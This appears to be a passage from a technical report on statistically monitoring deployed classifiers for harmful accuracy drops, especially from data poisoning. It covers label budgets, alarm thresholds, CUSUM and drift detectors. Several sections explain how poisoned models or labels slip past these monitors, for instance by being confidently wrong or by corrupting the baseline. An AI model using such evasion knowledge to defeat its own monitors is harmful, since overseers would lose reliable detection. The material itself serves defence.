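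They also prove that relying on unusual inputs alone has no useful worst-case guarantee, because accuracy can fall without a visible change in the inputs. A poisoned update can cause such a fall. MLDemon's regular minimum of labels gives some protection, but its guarantee assumes that accuracy changes gradually, and an update can lower accuracy by 30 points at once. If labels are 27 inputs apart at that moment, replacing all 150 labels in the estimate takes about 4,000 inputs, unless the anomaly score shortens the gap. An operator could avoid this delay by discarding the old labels and buying a new batch after every update.

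The policy also assumes that experts answer immediately and correctly. It tracks overall accuracy, so an operator who wants to protect each class would need a separate estimate and label budget for each one.

### Predicting errors without new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. This can be easier than predicting the correct class, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input that the first handles badly. The method has four steps:

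1. The operator trains the error predictor on labelled data, using the first model's known errors.
2. On separate labelled data, called the calibration set, the operator chooses one cut-off for actual errors and one for predicted errors. The aim is to flag as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping wrong flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags.
3. Once the model is in use, the predictor flags every live input whose predicted error is above the cut-off.
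4. The monitor compares the share of live inputs flagged with the calibration results.

The comparison uses two bounds:

L = (share of live inputs flagged) − (share of calibration inputs flagged wrongly) − margin

U = (share of calibration inputs flagged correctly) + margin

The monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds U by more than a chosen tolerance. The margins allow for chance and for repeated checking. Suppose the predictor flags 10% of the calibration inputs, 9% correctly and 1% wrongly. If it later flags 19% of live inputs, the monitor estimates that 18% are correctly flagged, up from 9%. It raises an alarm if the margins and tolerance total less than this 9-point increase.

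The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but only if wrong flags are no more common in live traffic than in the calibration set. This condition held about half the time in the experiments. When it failed, the rate of wrong flags in live traffic was often less than one percentage point higher than in the calibration set.

Amoukou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets. The method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. In a test on US census data, a model trained on data from one state was applied to data from other states and years. The main method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The error predictors were fairly inaccurate, so much of the method's performance came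 from the cut-offs.

This approach is poorly suited to detecting poisoning because the error predictor uses only the inputs. If an operator installs a poisoned model and the traffic stays the same, the predictor flags the same inputs as before and the monitor raises no alarm, however many new errors the model makes. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

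Retraining the predictor for each update helps only if the operator has clean labels. If the labels are poisoned, the new model's mistakes are counted as correct when they match those labels, so the predictor learns to predict no error on those inputs. According to Amoukou and colleagues, a model's own confidence can replace the predictor if it is well calibrated, meaning that the model is right about as often as its stated probabilities imply. Poisoning can ruin this calibration, since a model trained on wrong labels may repeat them with high confidence.

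### Correcting predicted labels with a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep a small supply of true labels and add many predicted ones. The predicted labels come from a second model, the labeller. In each period, the monitor estimates the deployed model's error rate as follows:

Error estimate = ηA + B − ηC

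- A is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the deployed model disagrees with the labeller.
- B is the share of truly labelled inputs on which the deployed model is wrong.
- C is the share of those same labelled inputs on which the deployed model disagrees with the labeller.
- η controls how much weight the predicted labels receive.

Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 unlabelled inputs. On 50 inputs with true labels, they disagree on 12%, but the deployed model is wrong on 24%. Disagreement therefore understates the error rate by 12 points on those 50 inputs. With η = 1, the formula adds the full 12 points to the 10% disagreement on the unlabelled inputs, giving an estimated error rate of 22%.

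The estimate is correct on average however bad the labeller is, as long as the true labels come from a random sample of current traffic and the operator sets η using only earlier data. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a tolerance. This rule limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the limit holds without any assumption about the labeller. In most of the experiments the limit was 25%, which is high for a monitor that watches many classes.

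The combined method raised alarms only slightly earlier than true labels alone. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, with one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures per time step. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone. A method without any true labels raised no alarm. In a test with a question-answering language model, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone at about step 530.

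A better labeller gave faster alarms. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeller and at step 450 with the strongest. Adding predicted labels widens the range of possible estimates, so the monitor must use larger margins, and a poor labeller can therefore make detection slower than it would be without them.

Poisoning the labeller therefore affects this method's speed but not its false-alarm guarantee. If a labeller trained on the same poisoned data repeats all of the deployed model's mistakes, A and C are both zero, and only the error rate on the true labels remains. The same happens when the deployed model acts as its own labeller and the monitor counts errors, because the model's labels always match its predictions. However, Zhang and colleagues got an earlier alarm from self-labelling, at step 760 instead of 790, with a score that also used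 the model's confidence. That advantage could disappear if poisoning made the model confidently wrong.

The true labels have no such protection. If they come from poisoned feedback, the formula corrects the estimate towards the attacker's answers. An old trusted set cannot replace them, because it is not a random sample of current traffic.

Adapting the method to one class is also difficult. The operator could count an error only when an input truly belongs to class A and the model assigns it to another class. But if A is rare, even a large fall in its recall barely changes that error rate or overall accuracy. The count would also rise if A became more common, even if its recall stayed the same.

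### Finding enough members of a rare class

Random sampling yields very few labels for rare classes. If a class makes up 0.5% of traffic, labeling 1,000 random inputs yields about five examples of it, and an operator would need to label about 20,000 to find 100. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) lists fraud detection and rare diseases among the areas where this is a problem.

People can build a trusted set with 100 examples of every class, even the rare ones. This changes the class frequencies but does not distort recall, as long as the examples represent their own class well.

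In live traffic, nobody knows the true classes in advance, so the operator has to sample by predicted class. Suppose 500 of 100,000 inputs belong to class A. A poisoned model recognises 300 of them and assigns the other 200 to class B. The operator buys 1,000 labels and divides them like this:

| Predicted class | Inputs | Labels bought | True members of A found (expected) | Inputs represented by each label |
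|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 75 | 4 |
| B | 5,000 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| All others | 94,600 | 400 | 0 | 236.5 |

The sample contains about 95 members of A, compared with five in a random sample of the same size. Multiplying each count by the number of inputs that a label represents gives 300 recognised members and 200 missed ones, for a recall of 60%. This estimate would typically be off by about 5 points by chance, compared with about 22 points for an estimate from only five members.

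Labelling only the inputs that the model assigned to A would measure precision but miss every member of A that the model assigned to another class. The operator also has to guess which classes those members went to. If an attack sent even a few to an unexpected class, one of them might be among the 400 inputs labelled in the last row. It would count as 236.5 missed members and lower the estimated recall from 60% to 41%.

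Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the inputs into groups, for instance by predicted class, and within each group they oversample inputs that look likely to be misclassified. To correct for this, they weight each result by p/q, where p is the input's chance of selection under plain random sampling and q is its actual chance. They then estimate the overall error rate by averaging the group estimates, weighted by group size.

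On handwritten digits, with 100 labels, forming groups and then choosing likely errors reduced the mean squared error of the estimate to about a ninth of its value under random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, with 50 labels, it reduced the error by a factor of 1.65. Choosing likely errors without first forming groups did slightly worse than random sampling on the cancer data, but better than the combined method on another set of digits.

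These gains apply to the overall error rate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give each group labels in proportion to its size, so a predicted class with 0.4% of the traffic would get only four of 1,000 labels. To measure recall for a rare class, an operator has to give its group more than a proportional share of the labels, as in the table above. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) observes that earlier grouping methods did not focus on rare categories and needed hundreds or thousands of labels.

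Poisoning can also make likely errors harder to select, because the selection often relies on the model's uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong about the inputs an attacker targeted, the operator rarely selects them. The weights keep the estimate correct on average, but most samples contain none of these errors, and the occasional sample that does greatly overstates how common they are. Reserving part of the budget for inputs chosen at random within each predicted class limits this problem, because the model's confidence doesn't affect those choices.

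## How large a drop must be to trigger an alarm

Recall measured on a sample of labelled examples varies by chance, even when neither the model nor its traffic has changed. Setting the threshold further below the baseline reduces the false alarms this variation causes, but makes the monitor more likely to miss real damage. Using more labelled examples lets an operator reduce both errors at once.

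### A single check

When experts label n members of a class and the model's true recall for that class is p, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

Suppose a model has 20 classes, each with a baseline recall of 92%. Every week experts label 100 new members of each class, and the monitor raises an alarm for any class whose measured recall is below 87%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 points, so the threshold is a little less than two standard errors below the baseline.

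With 100 examples, a score below 87% means at least 14 misses, when the expected number is eight. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of misses, the probability of 14 or more is 2.8%. With weekly checks, one class would trigger a false alarm about every 35 weeks. For twenty classes, the operator can expect about 29 false alarms a year from 1,040 checks.

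The same threshold often misses small real drops. If a class's true recall falls to 87%, the alarm goes off in only 43% of weeks. It goes off in 88% of weeks if recall falls to 82%, and in almost every week if recall falls to 62%.

This calculation assumes that the examples are new each week and that the operator knows the baseline exactly. A fixed trusted set has no weekly variation to allow for. A baseline measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 2.7 points, which raises the standard error of the difference to 3.8 points. With 1,000 baseline examples, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points.

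### How many labels a given drop requires

An operator can also start from the drop that matters and work out the number of labels. The engineering handbook page NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives this formula for a one-sided test:

N = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the baseline recall and p₁ is the lower recall that the operator wants to detect. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed drops. NIST gives the formula for defective products, but the operator can count each missed class member as a defect.

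The customary rates in factory inspection are 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. Those rates suit an inspector who checks one batch at a time, but in the 20-class example a 5% rate would produce 52 false alarms a year. One false alarm per thousand checks, or about one a year, is more practical. With that rate and a 90% chance of catching a true fall from 92% to 87%, z₁ is 3.09, z₂ is 1.28, and the formula gives about 645 labelled examples per class. Correcting for the fact that errors come in whole numbers adds 20 more. The corresponding alarm threshold is about 88.7%.

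| True recall falls from 92% to | Labels needed per class |
|---|---|
| 62% | 32 |
| 82% | 178 |
| 87% | 645 |
| 90% | 3,740 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The figure for a fall to 62% comes from an exact binomial calculation, because the normal approximation formula is unreliable for small samples. NIST suggests using the approximation only when a sample is expected to contain at least five successes and five failures, which requires at least 63 examples if the miss rate is 8%.

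At 645 labels per class, the weekly total rises from 2,000 to 12,900 labels. An operator who cannot collect that many has to accept more false alarms, a smaller chance of catching a 5-point drop, or a longer wait while labels accumulate.

### Checking many classes at once

Even with a 2.8% chance of a false alarm per class, the chance of at least one among 20 classes is 44% each week, provided the classes vary independently. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated chance of any false alarm by the number of checks. To hold that chance to 5% a week, each class is allowed 0.25%. With 100 labels per class, an alarm then requires at least 17 misses, or a score below 84%. This reduces false alarms from 29 a year to two or three, but if a class's true score drops to 87%, the weekly chance of catching it falls from 43% to 15%.

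The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. For each class, the operator calculates a p-value, which is the chance of a score at least as low as the one observed if recall had not changed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 classes and a 5% limit, the operator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.25%, and raises an alarm for the k classes with the smallest p-values.

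Suppose six classes have 15 misses each and the rest look normal. The p-value for 15 misses is 1.3%, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.25%, so that correction produces no alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg produces an alarm for all six classes, because its limit for the sixth-smallest p-value is 1.5%. This makes the procedure useful against an availability attack, which slightly lowers recall in many classes. It has no advantage when an attack damages one class and the others look normal, because the smallest p-value must still be below 0.25%.

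### Smaller groups, fewer labels in each

Subpopulation attacks are a reason to measure performance for groups within each class, but doing so spreads the same labels across more categories. Suppose the operator divides each class into ten equal groups, so that each of the 200 groups gets 10 labels a week. To keep the weekly chance of any false alarm at 5%, the operator must limit the chance for each group to 0.025%. A group then triggers an alarm only if there are at least six misses among its 10 labels.

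The table compares the two designs on two attacks. The first attack lowers recall by 60 points in a single group, and the second lowers it by 10 points throughout a class.

| | One score per class (100 labels) | Ten groups per class (10 labels each) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses needed for an alarm | 17 | 6 in one group |
| Chance of catching a 60-point fall in one group | 20% | 81% |
| Chance of catching a 10-point fall in the whole class | 64% | 4% |

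Checking small groups works much better than checking whole classes against the concentrated attack, but is nearly useless against the broad one. The operator can run both sets of checks on the same labels and give each half of the 5% allowance. The group checks still need six misses to trigger an alarm, because counts are whole numbers and six was already stricter than necessary. The class checks need 18 instead of 17. The chance of catching the concentrated attack stays at 81% or slightly more, while the chance of catching the broad one falls only from 64% to about 54%.

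The 81% depends on the operator choosing groups that concentrate the attacked inputs in a few of them. If those inputs are spread evenly over all ten groups, each group loses only 6 points, and 10 labels per group will almost always be too few to detect the damage. Groups can also be too small. With two labels per group, missing both would happen by chance 0.64% of the time, far above the allowance for any one group.

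### One threshold for rare and common classes

With a single threshold, the false alarm rate for a class depends on how many labels it has. The table shows how often an 87% threshold gives a false alarm, and the threshold that would limit false alarms to one in a thousand checks. Baseline recall is 92% in every row.

| Labels per week | False alarms with the threshold at 87% | Highest score that should raise an alarm |
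|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% of weeks | 65% |
| 100 | 2.8% of weeks | 82% |
| 1,000 | Practically never | 89.1% |

With the common threshold, the rare class alone raises about 11 false alarms a year. For the class with 1,000 labels, the threshold is needlessly low. A true fall to 88% in that class is more than four standard errors, but it would raise an alarm in only about 15% of weeks.

The size of drop that should trigger an alarm also depends on how difficult the class is. With 100 labels, the standard error is 1 point for a class with 99% recall and 4.6 points for a class with 70%. A rule that allows drops of up to 5 points in every class would give a false alarm in about 12% of weeks for the difficult class and almost never for the easy one.

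A confidence bound deals with both problems. The operator calculates the highest true recall that is reasonably compatible with the current sample and raises an alarm only if that value is below the baseline. The bound is further above the observed recall when the sample is small, which keeps the false-alarm rate about the same for every class. However, classes with fewer labels need a larger drop to trigger an alarm. With 20 labels, true recall has to fall to about 67% before a weekly alarm becomes more likely than not. The only ways to detect smaller drops as reliably are to collect more labels for the rare class or to combine several weeks of labels.

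Baselines for rare classes have a related fault. If the model recognised all 20 examples of a class at release, its recorded baseline is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so a single later miss would count as a drop. Pooling towards the common mean avoids this:

Pooled recall = (number correct + m × common mean) / (n + m)

The value of m sets the weight of the common mean and should be small if the classes really differ a lot. With m = 50 and a common mean of 92%, the class's baseline becomes 94.3%. The baseline of a class with 1,000 labels would hardly move.

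Pooling is riskier for current scores than for baselines because it shrinks the kind of drop in a single class that poisoning causes. If an attack leaves the rare class with 12 correct out of 20, its raw recall is 60% but its pooled recall is 83%. An operator can pool the baselines and still compare each week's raw count with them.

### Variation between training runs

The binomial calculation accounts for chance in the choice of test examples but not for chance in training. Most neural networks start with random weights and see their training examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds make somewhat different errors, so a class's recall can change when the model is updated even if the data stays the same.

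In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ten copies of an image classifier on each of several datasets. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.17 percentage points overall and four times that for the least stable class. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.25 points overall and 23 times that, or nearly 6 points, for the least stable class.

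Much of this difference follows from class size. If a model's errors on different pictures are independent, accuracy on a class with a tenth of the test pictures should vary about 3.2 times (√10) as much as overall accuracy, and accuracy on a class with a hundredth should vary about 10 times as much. Those are averages, so the least stable class will vary more. This explains most of the CIFAR-10 result but less of the CIFAR-100 result, which may also reflect real differences between copies.

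Small groups were also the least stable in a dataset of celebrity faces. The training data had 1,387 positive examples for men and 22,880 for women. For men, the share of positive examples that the model missed varied 4.6 times as much between copies as it did for the whole dataset.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) report the most extreme figures in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. They trained six networks 16 times each under many software configurations. In one set of runs on CIFAR-100, accuracy for camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, even though all the runs used the same random seed. The differences came from the software and hardware, for instance from rounding errors that depend on the order in which parallel calculations finish.

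But the test set contained only 21 camels, so the whole range is a difference of 11 pictures, and it is the largest among 100 classes. Pham and colleagues argue that small numbers are not the cause because other classes had similar numbers of pictures, but this doesn't follow, since all the classes were small. Their two mid-sized networks on CIFAR-10, tested on about 250 pictures per class, better show ordinary variation. The least stable class had a standard deviation of 2.8 points and a range of about 12 points.

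Some of the failures were certainly real. LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, recognised none of the 261 zeros in its test set after one run and all of them after another. Four of its 16 runs failed almost completely. Two related networks each had one run that failed on a single digit, while their other runs succeeded. An operator who saw only the per-class scores from such a run could easily mistake the failure for an attack.

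Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in test accuracy between ordinary runs does not reflect differences in model quality. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy varied by 0.15 points, but true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited new pictures of the same kind, varied by only an estimated 0.033 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the models that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

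If the same holds for each class, the standard error covers nearly all the variation in a monitor that uses fresh labels. But Jordan's main results concern overall accuracy. One copy of a model might label ambiguous animals as cats and another might label them as dogs, which would change the recall of both classes and leave overall accuracy almost the same. Jordan also checked pairs of test pictures and found only five pairs whose errors were linked by more than 2 percentage points. However, if a class's true recall varied by 2 points between runs, the link between any two of its pictures would be only about 0.04 points, far too small to detect with that check.

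Jordan also found two exceptions. When BERT-Large, a 2018 language model, was fine-tuned on a small task, its true accuracy varied by about 2.1 points between runs. Image classifiers varied more on unfamiliar data, where the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 points on sketches, compared with 0.034 points on ordinary photographs of the same objects. Distribution shift can therefore make the scores of successive updates less stable as well as lower.

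Recent work on language models also shows that accuracy varies more between runs in some question categories than in others. In *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about music recordings and videos had an overall accuracy of 91.6% to 99.1% over three seeds. Nearly all of the difference came from questions that ask for a comparison, where one run scored about 76% and another 100%. *Sherpa* (2026) trained a language model to teach other models, again with three seeds. The students' overall test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, but the standard deviations for individual categories ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, though a 24-point difference in one category is hard to dismiss.

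Training variation can also be as large as sampling error. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of models that search Latin texts, reports standard deviations between seeds of up to 0.029 on measures that run from 0 to 1. It describes this as comparable to the margins of its 95% confidence intervals, which were about 0.03 for the same search task. Such a margin is about two standard errors, so the largest standard deviation between seeds was roughly twice the standard error.

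Variation between retrainings can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a class's true recall varies around 92% with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 labels and a threshold of 87%, this variation raises the false-alarm rate from 2.8% to about 6%. With 645 labels and a threshold of 88.7%, the rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 8%, because more labels reduce sampling error but not training variation. A model whose recall is low by chance also stays in use until the next update, so it can trigger false alarms week after week.

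Fixing the seed does not solve this. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of a network's initial weights can produce as much disagreement between models as a new seed, and new training data changes far more than one bit. The randomness of the software and hardware can also be removed, but Zhuang and colleagues found that doing so increased the computing time of ten common networks by 1% to 111%.

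The direct solution is to train several copies of the model on trusted data and measure how much each class's recall varies between them. The threshold should account for only this variation, not for how difficult each class is. *Fair Comparison* (2021), which examines classifiers for closely similar categories such as bird species, measures the two separately. Where repeated training takes too much compute, the operator can estimate the variation more roughly from past updates.

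### Choosing a threshold by cost

Statistics can tell an operator how often each error will happen, but not which error is worse. In the loss that Ginart and colleagues use for their labelling policy, both errors cost the same. For poisoning, a missed attack usually costs far more than an unnecessary investigation. The expected yearly cost of a threshold is then

(false alarms per year × cost of each) + (attacks per year × chance of missing one × cost of a missed attack)

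Suppose investigating a false alarm costs $1,000 and the operator expects one attack a year that lowers recall in one class by 10 points. For simplicity, the monitor has one chance to catch the attack. The other figures come from the running example.

| Alarm below | False alarms per year | Chance of missing the attack | Yearly cost if a missed attack costs $50,000 | ... $1 million | ... $5 million |
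|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 183 | 2% | $184,000 | $203,000 | $283,000 |
| 87% | 29 | 12% | $35,000 | $147,000 | $620,000 |
| 84% | 2.5 | 36% | $20,000 | $360,000 | $1,788,000 |

Each of the three thresholds is the cheapest at one of the three costs of a missed attack. The cheaper choice between the 84% and 87% thresholds changes when a missed attack costs about 112 times as much as a false alarm. This break-even ratio is often more useful than a full calculation, because an operator may be confident that a missed attack costs more than 112 false alarms without being able to estimate its exact cost.

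The expected number of attacks is harder to estimate. If attacks come once in ten years instead of once a year, the break-even ratio rises to about 1,120. The attack rate also affects what share of alarms are caused by poisoning. The harm from each false alarm may increase over time, since people who investigate 183 of them a year are likely to take the next alarm less seriously.

The harm from errors also differs between classes. A malware detector might have a higher threshold for a ransomware family than for a family that only displays advertisements, and use more of its labels on the ransomware. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives similar advice for factories, where inspectors may allow less than the usual 5% or 10% risk of whichever error is more expensive.

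### When the baseline may already be poisoned

All of these thresholds depend on a baseline from before the attack, and an operator whose first training set was poisoned does not have one.

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, propose a way to check a dataset without any clean examples of the same kind. Their method, DIVA, estimates how a model trained on the suspect data would score on clean data and compares this with its score on the suspect data itself. A large difference suggests that the model has learned wrong labels, which count as correct only in the suspect data. The method has five steps:

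1. The developers collect other datasets that they know to be clean and make poisoned and randomly mislabelled versions of each.
2. They train a classifier on every version and record its accuracy on clean test examples.
3. They describe every version with more than 20 complexity measures, such as how much the classes overlap, and fit a regression that predicts clean accuracy from these measures.
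4. For a new dataset, the operator measures a classifier's accuracy on the suspect data and uses the regression to estimate its clean accuracy.
5. The operator flags the dataset if the measured accuracy exceeds the estimate by more than a threshold.

Chang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as a percentage of the measured accuracy. With a tolerance of 5% and a measured accuracy of 90%, the threshold would be a drop of 4.5 points.

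The estimates are not precise enough for such a small threshold. On ten real datasets, predicted clean accuracy was typically off by 10 to 12 points. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DIVA scored 0.76 at ranking poisoned datasets above clean ones for the attack used to build its regression. It scored 0.78 and 0.60 for two other attacks. The 0.60 was for an attack that did little damage on half of the datasets.

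In a test on artificial datasets, Chang and colleagues set the threshold so that DIVA wrongly flagged only 2% of clean ones. It then detected 12% of the datasets in which the attacker had poisoned 5% of the examples, 28% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 66% at 40%. DIVA also wrongly flagged 28% of unpoisoned datasets when 20% of their labels were mislabelled at random.

A single threshold also worked unevenly across datasets, much as it does across rare and common classes. In another test, DIVA falsely flagged 28% of clean datasets that were hard to classify and missed every easy dataset with 5% or 10% poison. The researchers tested only flipped labels in two-class problems. They suggest comparing each class with all the others when there are more than two, but did not try it. A 10-point error would hide a subpopulation attack that lowers accuracy by 1 or 2 points, and a backdoor need not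 lower clean accuracy at all. DIVA may help to reject a heavily corrupted dataset before anyone records a baseline from it, but it cannot replace a trusted set for measuring per-class recall.

### Missing standards

No official standard specifies which threshold, error rate or number of labels operators should use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of trusted guidelines as a problem for every kind of monitoring it examined. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Others said it was unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly.

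One participant called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". This is one anonymous opinion, so it doesn't show how often uncertainty goes unrecorded, and the report that quotes it focuses more on generative AI than on classifiers. However, the opinion is consistent with a survey by Pham and colleagues, in which 84% of 901 researchers and practitioners did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware alone can make identical training runs differ.

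Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't propose numbers, so an operator has to choose a threshold and record the reasons. The operator can also easily record the uncertainty of each score. For example, a recall of 86% measured on 100 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 91%, which is compatible with a drop of 1 to 14 points from the 92% baseline.

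## Checking continuously without piling up false alarms

A threshold that rarely gives a false alarm in one check gives many over a year of daily checks. In the running example, a class with a true recall of 92% has a 2.8% chance of scoring below the 87% threshold on 100 new labels. If the operator collects 100 new labels for that class every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% within a week and 57% within 30 days. Over a year, the operator can expect about ten false alarms for that class and about 200 across all 20 classes.

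Pooling each day's labels into a growing total does not solve this, because although the total becomes more precise, every check is another chance to be misled. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no results with a true average of 60% and calculated the usual lower bound on that average, set to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as results arrived, up to a total of 1,000, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%. An operator who keeps checking such a bound indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

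The average time between false alarms and the detection delay describe a continuous monitor better than the error rate of one check. The first is how long the monitor runs on a healthy class, on average, before it raises an alarm. The second is the time from the start of a real drop to the alarm. The documentation of the statistics software SAS uses the term average run length for the expected number of samples before a signal, which should be long while a process is on target and short after it shifts.

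When each check uses new labels, the chance of an alarm per check determines both the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real fall. In the running example, false alarms come about 35 checks apart, and a fall to 87% takes an average of 2.3 checks to detect. Moving the threshold lengthens both times or shortens both, so a monitor has to use the labels differently to improve one without worsening the other.

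### The CUSUM chart

The simplest remedy is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which comes from factory quality control. It keeps a score for each class and updates it after every label:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is 1 if the model missed the latest labelled member of the class and 0 if it recognised it. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit. The constant k lies between the healthy miss rate, p₀, and the miss rate the operator wants to detect, p₁:

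k = ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)) / ln(p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)))

For miss rates of 8% and 18%, k is 0.124, almost exactly 1/8. Multiplying everything by eight gives whole numbers, so a miss adds 7 to the score and a correct answer subtracts 1. The score never goes below zero. A healthy class has a miss about every 12 labels, so its score keeps returning to zero. If more than one label in eight is a miss, the score tends to climb.

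The table follows one class after an attack, with the limit set at 41.

| Label | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 7 |
| 3–4 | Both correct | 5 |
| 5 | Missed | 12 |
| 6 | Correct | 11 |
| 7–8 | Both missed | 25 |
| 9–10 | Both correct | 23 |
| 11 | Missed | 30 |
| 12 | Correct | 29 |
| 13 | Missed | 36 |
| 14 | Correct | 35 |
| 15 | Missed | 42 (alarm) |

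With this limit, false alarms are about as rare as with the weekly 87% threshold, but large drops trigger an alarm much sooner. The figures below show the average number of labels before an alarm. Those for the weekly check are based on the drop beginning at the start of a week, which favours that method.

| True recall | Weekly check of 100 labels | CUSUM with a limit of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (false alarms) | 3,500 | 3,700 |
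| 87% | 230 | 230 |
| 82% | 114 | 79 |
| 62% | 100 | 20 |

The CUSUM has no advantage in detecting the fall to 87% because its k is set for a larger drop. Reynolds and Stoumbos developed a CUSUM for results that arrive one at a time and found that it detects a changed proportion "substantially faster" than the traditional method of grouping items into samples. They also showed that their CUSUM is equivalent to a chart that counts the items between errors.

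With a limit of 41, monitoring 20 classes would still produce a false alarm about every two weeks. Raising the limit to 69 reduces this to about one a year across all 20 classes, but increases the average delay in detecting a fall to 82% from 79 labels to about 143.

These calculations assume the healthy miss rate is known exactly, but in practice it is always an estimate. If the class's true recall was 90% all along and the operator recorded 92%, a CUSUM with a limit of 41 gives a false alarm about every 860 labels instead of every 3,700. The extra labels for a good baseline therefore matter more here than in a single check, because a small error in the baseline adds to the score with every new label.

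### DDM and EDDM

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own continuous monitors, called drift detectors. Most estimate the healthy error rate from the stream itself, and they usually replace the model after an alarm.

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After i labelled inputs, it calculates the model's overall error rate, pᵢ, and the standard deviation sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It also records the values at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It raises an alarm when

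pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min

A lower threshold, which uses 2s_min, triggers a warning. After an alarm, DDM trains a new model on the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm.

DDM responds more slowly after a long healthy history because pᵢ averages all the labels since the last reset. If the error rate doubles from 8% to 16% after 1,000 healthy labels, DDM needs about 280 more labels to raise an alarm, compared with about 730 after 10,000 healthy labels.

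Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data streams. In one, the two classes suddenly swapped definitions, and a neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single time. But each class made up half of the examples in every artificial stream, so those tests could not show how DDM handles rare classes.

DDM is poor at detecting a drop in a single class's recall because it monitors only the overall error rate. When a class with 0.5% of the inputs loses 30 points of recall, the overall error rate rises by just 0.15 points, but after 10,000 labels at an 8% error rate, DDM's alarm level is 0.8 points above the lowest rate recorded. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) gives an example with 100 inputs in which DDM misses a drop even in a class with 20% of the inputs. The model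 at first misses 5 of the 20 members of the smaller class and mislabels 15 members of the other. Later it misses 15 members of the smaller class and mislabels 5 of the other. The smaller class's recall falls from 75% to 25%, but DDM doesn't detect the change because the model makes 20 errors in both cases.

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between errors, meaning the number of inputs from one error to the next. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*, a page of documentation for a Python library, gives the rule. If p′ᵢ is the average distance so far and s′ᵢ its standard deviation, EDDM raises an alarm when

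(p′ᵢ + 2s′ᵢ) / (p′_max + 2s′_max) < 0.90

The denominator is the highest value the numerator has reached so far, and a ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning. At an 8% error rate, the average distance between errors is 12.5 inputs and the numerator is about 36.5. A lasting rise in the error rate to about 8.9% is enough to lower the ratio to 0.90.

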